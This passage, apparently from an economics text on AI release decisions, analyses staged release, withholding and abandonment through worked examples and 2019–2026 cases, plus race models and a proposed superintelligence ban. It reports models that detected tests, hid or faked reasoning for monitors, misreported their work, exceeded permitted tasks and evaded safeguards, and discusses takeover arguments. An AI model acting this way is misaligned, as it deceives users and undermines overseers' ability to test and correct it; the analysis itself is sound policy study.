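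Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They look for the best rule when a regulator doesn't know how much a company has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. The best rule they find is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can expand the technology by each date and changes as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might cap a system at 10,000 users in the first month and plan to allow a million in the second, but keep the cap at 10,000 if the first month goes badly. The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and doesn't intervene as long as the company stays within it.

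Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst-case result. Their proof assumes that the company is more eager to expand than society is, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. If a company this eager still expands more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to be able to stop later, and society benefits from its caution. They also prove that, among rules with the same worst-case guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

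A cap does not help when a company is too cautious, for example because it is terrified of lawsuits. The regulator also has to measure how far the technology has spread and be able to stop it spreading further, which is easier with a hosted chatbot than with a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the choice of limits to democratic debate. They wrote in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal.

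Restricted release is a way of learning from use while limiting the harm. In the two-year example, suppose that selected users would produce 30 percent of the first year's benefits if the system is harmless and only 5 percent of the $500 million harm if it isn't. If the company learns the truth from their experience, restricted release is worth:

0.8 × ($30 million + $100 million) − 0.2 × $25 million = $99 million

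The company's choices for the first year then compare as follows:

| Who gets the system in the first year | Value if time reveals the danger | Value if only use reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | $60 million | $60 million |
| Selected users | $99 million | $99 million |
| Nobody | $80 million | $0 |

The last figure is zero because a company that has learned nothing after a year faces the same 20 percent risk with only one year of benefits left. Releasing the system would lose $20 million on average, so the company never releases it, which is the situation Gans worries about.

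The value of a restricted release depends on which users are selected. If they produced just 5 percent of the benefits and 5 percent of the harm, the release would be worth $79 million, slightly less than waiting for the danger to become apparent. A developer therefore needs users who have a lot to gain from the system and are unlikely to do damage with it.

### GPT-2

OpenAI ran the best-known early experiment with staged release in 2019. It announced GPT-2 in February but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that the full model would be misused. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. During those months, four research organizations studied the full model.

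The researchers found that people considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's, and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's output, which it considered too low to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The nine-month delay did the public little harm, since few people had any use for GPT-2. But releasing the smaller versions first gave only limited evidence about whether OpenAI's fear was justified, because OpenAI was worried about what the largest one could do. In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two computer science graduates published their own copy of it, made with donated computing power. After that, OpenAI could delay misuse only by people who didn't know about the copy or didn't trust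 it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had a more specific fear about the model's skill at hacking. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the company's warning that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely."

A restricted release was more useful than withholding the model because similar models were expected within a few months. Withholding it would have kept it from criminals until then, but their targets would have been just as vulnerable when those models appeared. A restricted release gave selected users time to repair software flaws, and those repairs would last.

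Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the first users, who included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since it presumably charges more for the model than it pays to run it.

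Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was inviting about 150 more organizations to join. Each partner had found around 200 flaws on average in eight weeks. These findings are the best evidence that a restricted release has produced real benefits, although finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the update.

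The main drawback for Anthropic was the delay. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post on techtrenches.dev. The public waited nine weeks after the announcement for access.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* says its classifiers block suspicious requests about hacking, biological research and copying the model's abilities. Only vetted partners received the full-strength version, Mythos 5. Fortune reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that Anthropic also quietly downgraded some requests to Fable 5 and changed course after users complained. Secrecy adds to the safeguard's burden on users, because those who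 don't know they are getting a weaker answer can't look for a better one elsewhere.

It is harder to say whether the feared harm occurred. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* (2026) summarizes a cynical view that complaints after the release were mostly about classifiers blocking harmless requests. But this was only days after the launch, and a criminal who had bypassed the classifiers would have had good reason to keep quiet. Restricting which customers could use the model also did not prevent accidents during testing, when Mythos 5 published its malicious software package.

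### OpenAI's Astra models

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI tested an early version on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. OpenAI says the model also found and exploited two flaws during this test that nobody had known about.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began a phased release on September 3, initially only to businesses, so that they could fix their vulnerabilities first. OpenAI's reasoning was similar to Anthropic's, but OpenAI relied more on limiting what the released model would do. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack, and that other systems can stop a task that looks like hacking. A company's administrator has to switch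 the model on before employees can use it. OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate requests.

This approach gives most people most of the benefits immediately, but it works only if the restrictions hold and the model is otherwise safe. OpenAI's evidence that Astra was otherwise safe was mixed. The company said Astra hadn't tried to go beyond its authorized tasks in testing. But according to the podcast host Rodriguez (2026), the model detected about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez also says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

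OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, dropping plans in late September to release it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did, sometimes by misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

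The model nonetheless wrote better and was less likely to give up before finishing a job, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. This persistence may be connected to its faults, because an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should ask permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain called the balance difficult and that OpenAI would investigate what had gone wrong.

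A restricted release would have been less useful for GPT-6.1 Astra than it was for Mythos. The danger from Mythos depended on who used it, so Anthropic could reduce the risk by choosing its users, but GPT-6.1 Astra might have misled any user, however trustworthy. Selected customers could have helped OpenAI measure the problem, but OpenAI's own staff had already found it.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had by then overtaken the old Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The new Astra scored 62 on that index, about five points more than the old one and two more than Carbon, but three fewer than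 Fable 5.2.

So OpenAI fell behind for a few weeks and then recovered part of the loss. Its customers lost less, because they could keep using the old Astra or switch to a competitor. They also got a replacement that, OpenAI says, did better than the old Astra on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost per task. That result doesn't show that the new model is more honest about its work, which was the concern that caused the delay. Because customers never had GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can say how much harm it would have done them.

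### Models the public can't use

Companies may restrict a launch for safety, but they also do so when they are short of computing power or want to find ordinary bugs. In October, Google at first gave only selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon, then the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index. Google's reasons are unclear. Without a stated danger, no one can judge whether the restriction prevented one, so the case provides little evidence about the benefits of caution.

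Anthropic's plan not to release its "Model 2" is hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the internal model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic didn't intend to release it. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Model 2 may be too specialized to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors advance.

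If Model 2 is too specialized, customers lose almost nothing when Anthropic withholds it. If it is too dangerous, withholding it makes the public safer from misuse, but not from accidents inside the company. If Anthropic uses the model to build better ones, the company also gains an advantage over competitors that can't buy access. Keeping a model internal is therefore a weaker restraint than it may seem.

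According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic paused the general release of newer models in November and will keep some of them off the market until its classifiers against misuse improve. Tying the release to better classifiers makes more sense than setting a date, because the safeguards may take longer than planned. But Anthropic itself decides when the classifiers are good enough.

Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays", but he put no figure on them. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic also warned investors more generally, in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. This warning is more credible than a blog post would be because Anthropic could be liable for false statements in a prospectus.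 But companies list almost every conceivable risk in these documents, so the warning doesn't show that the losses were large.

Anthropic also kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day the delays made headlines. Index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that investors approved of the delays, but investors evidently didn't expect them to be disastrous.

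### Who gets chosen

Restricted access tends to favor large companies. Most of the launch partners Anthropic named for Mythos were among the richest organizations in the world, and OpenAI let businesses use Astra before individuals could. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) complains that every AI developer "now has a model you can't use."

Starting with such companies makes sense for security work because billions of people use their software. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, small businesses benefit without using Mythos themselves. But nobody in the program is likely to check the software that a small business wrote for itself. Mythos is also a general-purpose model that was Anthropic's best at coding, so a partner could gain a commercial advantage by using it for more than defense.

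Governments have begun to influence who gets access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that in June the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request and told the government who they were. OpenAI published the full system card 13 days later. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that after the government restricted exports of Mythos 5, the company needed government approval to restore access for a set of American organizations. Officials may know more than a company about national security threats, but they may also favor domestic firms or political allies.

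Developers could reduce the unfairness of restricting access by choosing users based on the software those users maintain, publishing the selection criteria, and reserving places for small organizations and independent researchers. Setting a date to review each restriction would also help. Anthropic announced Mythos 5 with the goal of widening access, but its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to a small group.

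### What selected users can't find

A trial with carefully chosen users reveals a system's errors better than its potential for misuse. If Mythos had often given wrong answers, its partners would have noticed. But they were security teams with reputations to protect, so their behavior doesn't show what a criminal would do with the same model. To learn about misuse, a developer has to pay people to attack the system, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

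Hired attackers also miss some vulnerabilities. Critics of Fable 5's release, summarized by Improve the News, argued that no such testing had reliably predicted what real adversaries would do at scale. They also said the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress in getting around the model's safeguards during initial testing.

Imperfect tests weaken the argument for waiting. In the two-year example, suppose that a year of testing would catch only half of dangerous systems. If the company released every system that passed, waiting would be worth 0.8 × $100 million − 0.1 × $500 million, or $30 million, half as much as releasing immediately. Waiting is better only if the tests catch more than 80 percent of dangerous systems. Developers rarely know whether their tests are that good, and it is harder to find out when a model can distinguish tests from real use.

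Mowshowitz accepts that the major developers already test their models and have outsiders test them too, but he doubts that the results affect what gets released. The Astra models provide evidence both for and against his view. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 because of a bad result, but released GPT-6 when its testers couldn't reach a conclusion. Treating an inconclusive test as a pass makes sense for a product that can do only limited harm, but is much riskier for one with critical hacking ability.

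### When nothing happens

If a developer restricts a model and no disaster follows, supporters can credit the restriction and critics can say the danger was imaginary. Both explanations fit GPT-2, but the critics have somewhat better evidence, because anyone could download the full model after November 2019 and no great wave of misuse followed. The restriction had probably prevented little, though OpenAI could not have known that in February 2019.

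Mythos has left more evidence. Partners can count the flaws they repaired, and investigators can check whether criminals later tried to exploit the same flaws on computers without the updates. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, which suggests that Anthropic was right to expect others to catch up soon. Defenders therefore had only a short head start, and the flaws they didn't fix in that time are now more exposed.

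Outsiders have much less evidence to judge by when a company only announces that it is withholding a system. Techtrenches.dev points out that only Anthropic's own documents show when it had planned to train its next model, and that nobody else can audit the delay. Outsiders also can't audit claims about a model that the public has never seen. Anthropic could make its claims easier to check by giving independent evaluators the test results behind each decision, along with a prediction of what would go wrong if it released the model. If a competitor then released a similar model, everyone could see whether the prediction came true.

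## When a project should be abandoned

Abandoning a system gives up all of its benefits, while delaying it only postpones them. Abandonment therefore makes sense only when no affordable work would bring the risk below the break-even point, or when a safer project would meet the same need.

Suppose a system is worth $100 million if it works and does $900 million of harm if it fails. The company would break even on average if the chance of failure were 10 percent. Testing gives an estimate of 20 percent, so releasing the system would lose $100 million on average. More safety work would lower the risk to 5 percent, and the system would then be worth $50 million on average, minus the cost of the work. The company should do the work if it costs $30 million but drop the project if it costs $60 million, even though the work would bring the risk well below 10 percent. Even at $30 million, the company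 should drop the project if the same team could instead build a simpler system that meets the same need and is worth more than the remaining $20 million.

Safety work can also fail. If the $30 million buys only an even chance of success, and the company would have to drop the system after a failure, going on loses $5 million on average. But suppose the first $5 million of work shows whether the rest will succeed. Paying for that stage is then worth:

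0.5 × ($50 million − $25 million) − $5 million = $7.5 million

The company should pay for the first stage and stop if the result is bad.

### Money already spent

Suppose the company that needs $60 million of safety work has already spent $200 million on the system. It will lose $200 million if it stops and an average of $210 million if it continues. Economists call the $200 million already spent a sunk cost, and it's no reason to continue because it's gone either way.

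Money already spent on a project can still affect whether it is worth finishing. A company that already has good data and a trained model may need to spend less to finish, and it should count that saving when deciding whether to continue. Past spending can also warn of future overruns, since a project that has cost twice its budget so far will probably cost more than planned to finish.

People often count sunk costs when deciding whether to abandon a project, because stopping turns a possible loss into a certain one and whoever approved the project has to admit that it failed. At an AI company, the manager who decides whether a model is safe enough may have spent a year training it, while strangers would suffer most of the harm if the manager is wrong. Companies can reduce this bias by writing down, before they start, what would make them stop, or by letting someone else decide. Some companies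 do abandon projects after spending large sums. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxis.

### Why organizations drop AI systems

Most writing on responsible AI discusses systems that people already use. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organizations stop building or using AI systems, or never start. They collected possible reasons from academic papers, journalism and industry reports, sorted them into six groups, and checked them against two sets of real cases.

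One set of cases came from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries in October 2025, 143 mentioned a response such as suspension or withdrawal, and 91 of those involved a system that was actually abandoned. The other set came from an anonymous survey of people who commission, build or oversee AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five that respondents thought their organizations should have abandoned but didn't.

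| Reason for abandoning the system | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (12 abandoned projects) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from users, employees or critics | 45 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Trouble with data, training or performance | 23 | 11 |
| Changed priorities or weak support inside the organization | 10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, computing power, time or skills | 4 | 6 |

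Many cases had several reasons, and the paper's text gives slightly different incident counts for four of the six reasons. The "ethical concerns" category includes misuse and unsafe use as well as discrimination and privacy.

The two sets differ so much mainly because they came from different sources. An incident database lists systems that caused a controversy, and 85 percent of the abandoned ones were already in use. Outsiders also seldom see a company's budget. The survey reached projects that had never made the news, but it covered only 12, found through professional networks and mailing lists, so it can't show how common each reason is.

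Even so, the survey suggests that ethics rarely stops a project by itself before release. In all three projects where ethics played a part, the developers also had technical problems. None of the five projects that went ahead against a respondent's judgment involved an ethical objection. In one of the five, the respondent had warned that a system for extracting details from leases would make things up, but the client wanted AI.

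Public explanations can be misleading too. Critics worried that Stanford's language model Alpaca would spread misinformation, but when Stanford took it down, a spokesperson publicly cited only the cost of maintaining it. Chappidi and Singh conclude that cost may influence companies more than ethics does, and suggest reminding them what lawsuits and investigations would cost. Such reminders would help only where the law makes a developer pay for the harm.

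Organizations also tend to stop late. Four of the survey's teams couldn't get a reliable set of correct answers to check their systems against, but two of them didn't stop until they were training models. Most respondents described no set procedure for deciding whether to continue.

Abandoned systems often come back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video surveillance program and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Several survey respondents expected to try again with more time or staff. Trying again is reasonable if the project lacked staff, but if it was dangerous, someone should first show that the danger has fallen.

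### Facial recognition

Askell and colleagues count lost revenue among the costs of responsible development. They give the example of a company that refuses to build a facial recognition system because it could undermine civil liberties. Several companies accepted such a loss in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred the police from using its software for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell facial recognition technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

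Only IBM gave up the product, while Amazon and Microsoft refused to sell it to police. Police could still buy facial recognition from other companies, including Clearview AI, which had built its database from photographs it collected online. If a department switched suppliers, the withdrawal reduced harm only if the new software did less harm than the old software would have. It could even have increased harm if the new software was less accurate or its seller less careful.

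A company can also drop just the most dangerous part of a system. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the rest. This is often better than abandoning the whole product, if the removed part was the source of the danger.

### Whether to stop building superintelligence

Superintelligence is the largest AI project that anyone has proposed abandoning. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that sufficiently intelligent AIs will develop goals of their own that conflict with ours, and that people would lose the conflict. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for decades. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

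According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky considers any measure short of total prohibition meaningless, including testing models and studying their inner workings. On this view, no safety work that developers could realistically do would lower the risk enough to justify a project. If disaster is nearly certain, a project should be abandoned even under Bostrom's now-or-never calculation, in which never launching is best once the chance of failure passes about 97 percent.

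Lawfare's review of the book objects that its thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If someone gives the pessimistic answer to each question an 80 percent chance, assuming the pessimists are right about the earlier ones, the risk of disaster is 51 percent. Disaster is then far from certain, but a risk that high can still justify waiting for years if safety research is making progress. A reader can therefore reject the book's confidence and still support a long halt.

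Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty with strict monitoring and enforcement. On the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents for checking that countries comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, works out such a proposal. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe, so it is a delay with no fixed end. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

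### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

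The definition of superintelligence changed before the sponsors unveiled the bill. The summary, from early September, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The ban in the unveiled bill applied to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

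The sponsors argue that developers won't stop on their own. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to halt or pause development if their models became too dangerous to operate safely. It accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month weakens the accusation only a little, because OpenAI was selling a replacement within weeks.

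The bill might also ban much more than superintelligence. Nobody could develop, own, fund or use a system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to deceive people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate research. If so, the ban would cover models that companies already use, and society would lose benefits it has now as well as ones it hopes for. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI. That bill could avoid some of this problem if it carefully defined "recursive self-improvement", a phrase the September bill uses once and never defines.

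The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes a ban on superintelligence. ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs, and that these benefits are already tangible while the worst risks remain speculative. It wants safety research to continue alongside development. It also says that China wouldn't stop, so under a ban the United States would lose its lead and the danger would remain. President Trump likewise treats superintelligence as a race that the United States has to win.

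Comparing tangible benefits with speculative risks is somewhat unfair, because the tangible benefits come from existing systems, and the additional benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its harms. A better version of the objection is that a ban gives up those additional benefits forever, even if researchers later learn to build such systems safely. How much that matters depends on whether safer AI could do the same work. A ban would give up relatively little if specialized systems could find most of the same cures, but an enormous amount if only a superintelligence could find them. Nobody knows which is true, though Casar is hoping for the former, since he says the bill would still allow medical breakthroughs.

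Even some people who share the sponsors' fears have reservations about their approach. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach" and has urged Trump to seek an enforceable deal with China. The sponsors also want international agreements, but wouldn't wait for one before acting at home.

### Models that stay inside the company

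In November, people inside the leading AI companies raised the question of abandoning projects. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources are more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some employees think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

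They disagree about whether more work would reduce the risk enough, which determines whether a project should be delayed or abandoned. Two of the problems they describe make that hard to judge. Models trained by trial and error get better at cheating on the tests that reward them, including by getting around safeguards. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A developer that can't trust a model's test results or stated reasoning may be unable to tell whether its safety work has succeeded.

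Two dozen sources are too few to show how widespread these views are, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But the companies didn't dismiss the concern in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

One option under debate is to keep future frontier models for internal use. A company that does this hasn't abandoned the model, because it still runs it and profits from it. Axios reported, for example, that Anthropic's staff used the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agent work and data generation. The public can benefit too. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can use the proof without access to the model. Business Today's *Stop training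 new models* describes a proposal to extend this approach, in which companies would offer products for business, science and mathematics without releasing the models' full abilities.

Internal use keeps customers from misusing a model, but it doesn't rule out theft or accidents like the Hugging Face breach. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Sanders and Casar bill would ban internal use of the systems it covers for much the same reason.

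Keeping a dangerous model internal can be worse than releasing it. Suppose a release would bring $100 million in benefits and $120 million in expected harm, for an expected loss of $20 million. If internal use brings a tenth of the benefits but three-tenths of the harm, the expected loss is $26 million. The company would do better to stop using the model, and to delete its weights because thieves could still steal a stored copy.

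Companies may find it hard to abandon a project even when their own staff are frightened. Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the more senior employees are, the more they worry, and that researchers can only "nudge" models toward better behavior. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear that less responsible competitors would build the same systems first.

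## How rivals change the decision to slow down

It can be rational to fear that a less responsible competitor will reach the market first. A company that delays a system to make it safer loses sales to its rivals, while much of the benefit of the added safety goes to the public.

Suppose two companies, A and B, are building similar systems for a market worth $20 billion in profit. Each can spend six months on safety work or skip it. If they launch together, they split the profit evenly. If only one skips the safety work, it launches first and takes $16 billion, leaving $4 billion for the other. Every rushed system might also cause an accident that scares customers away from both companies, which costs each of them $3 billion on average. Their expected profits are then:

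| | B is careful | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | A: $10 billion, B: $10 billion | A: $1 billion, B: $13 billion |
| A rushes | A: $13 billion, B: $1 billion | A: $4 billion, B: $4 billion |

Whatever B does, A makes $3 billion more by rushing, and B faces the same choice. So both rush, and each makes $4 billion instead of $10 billion.

Suppose each rushed system also causes $10 billion of expected harm to the public. If both companies are rushing and A alone decides to be careful, B gains $9 billion and the public gains $10 billion, but A loses $3 billion. Society is $16 billion better off overall, but A's loss gives its shareholders a reason to replace its managers.

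Askell and colleagues call a race to cut safety a collective action problem, meaning that everyone involved would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so. Such problems can benefit outsiders, as when a price war lowers prices for customers. A race to cut safety, however, hurts the public as well as the companies.

### How much it's worth to be first

The companies rush because launching first is so profitable. If the first company took only $12 billion and the second got $8 billion, each would do better by being careful, whatever the other did.

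Askell and colleagues list several sources of first-mover advantage. A company that can patent its inventions or keep them secret can continue to sell a better product, and its customers may find switching inconvenient. It can also acquire scarce computer hardware, data and researchers before its rivals. A large early company can spread the cost of its research over more products. These advantages are worth more if latecomers can't catch up quickly.

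But latecomers have advantages too. They can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for clearer regulations. They may also adapt more easily because they haven't committed to one approach. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first, and accept that a first-mover advantage in AI might be weak or nonexistent. In that case, companies would have much less reason to cut back on safety.

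The evidence from AI is mixed. OpenAI fell behind for only a few weeks after it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that a short delay doesn't have to be ruinous. However, companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so one company's lead could start to grow by itself. Being first would then be worth much more than it was in 2019, and a company might be reluctant to delay by even a few weeks.

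### When companies can cooperate

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety:

1. High trust: each company is confident that the others will be careful.
2. Shared upside: the companies do well if they are all careful, as with the $10 billion each in the example.
3. Low exposure: a company doesn't lose much by being careful when its rival isn't.
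4. Low advantage: a company doesn't gain much by rushing when its rival is careful.
5. Shared downside: the companies do badly if they all rush.

Trust alone can't solve the problem in the table, because A makes more by rushing even if it is certain that B will be careful. But suppose courts treat the more careful company's practices as the normal standard and charge a company $4 billion for falling short. A company that rushes alone then makes only $9 billion. If both rush, the courts have no better standard to apply, and neither pays. Each company should now be careful if it thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to do the same, and rush if the chance is lower.

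Companies in a real race also choose more than once, so they can build trust gradually and punish a rival that breaks its word. They can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues point to the American nuclear industry, whose companies inspect one another's plants through an organization backed by a government regulator.

### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams differ in ability, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team builds the AI, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster is. The teams also differ in "enmity", or how much they would mind a rival winning. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

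If two teams know each other's abilities, the chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 100 percent. The lead is measured as a fraction of the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The chance falls as the lead shrinks, so the closest races are the most dangerous. With a lead of 20 percent and full enmity, the chance is 20 percent. If enmity is half as strong, the chance is 40 percent, because the team that is behind would rather let a fairly careful leader win than beat it with a more dangerous AI.

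The teams in that model choose only once, while *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and decide when to stop. Both advance at the same speed, and a company that stops can't start again. Each company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Progress also brings a risk of disaster that would end both companies' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears, though they can keep selling what they have already built.

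Suppose a month of progress raises a company's profits by 5 percent, and a month of its rival's progress lowers them by 4 percent. If both advance, each gains only about 1 percent a month, so both would prefer to stop together once the monthly risk of disaster passes 1 percent. But each would gain by advancing alone until the risk reaches 5 percent. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at 5 percent, because each knows the other will then have no reason to continue. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading company stops no earlier than it would if its rival had never made progress, and no later than it would if it kept wrongly believing its rival was about to stop.

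Stopping is harder if rivals take time to notice, because the company that stops first falls behind in the meantime and the danger continues. If the companies are slow enough to notice, both may keep racing until the disaster happens. But in the example, if the monthly risk is already 6 percent and the companies discount future profits by 2 percent a month, this is possible only if a company takes more than about four years on average to notice that its rival has stopped.

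Distrust is a bigger obstacle. If each company thinks the other will probably never stop, both race until disaster, even if each would have stopped had it known the other was willing to. Better monitoring can make this worse. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each company thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. Taking a year as the unit of time, both can still stop at once if confirming that the other has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, a company can risk stopping first and waiting for the other to notice.

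These results don't show how soon real companies would stop, because the companies in the model know the risk at every stage and real ones don't. The assumption that the danger disappears when development stops is also optimistic, since people can misuse a finished AI system.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. The first to deploy it takes nearly the whole prize, but a disaster would hurt both equally. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, deployment costs $10 billion, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs each player $1 trillion. Deploying first is then worth:

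0.8 × $100 billion − 0.2 × $1,000 billion − $10 billion = −$130 billion

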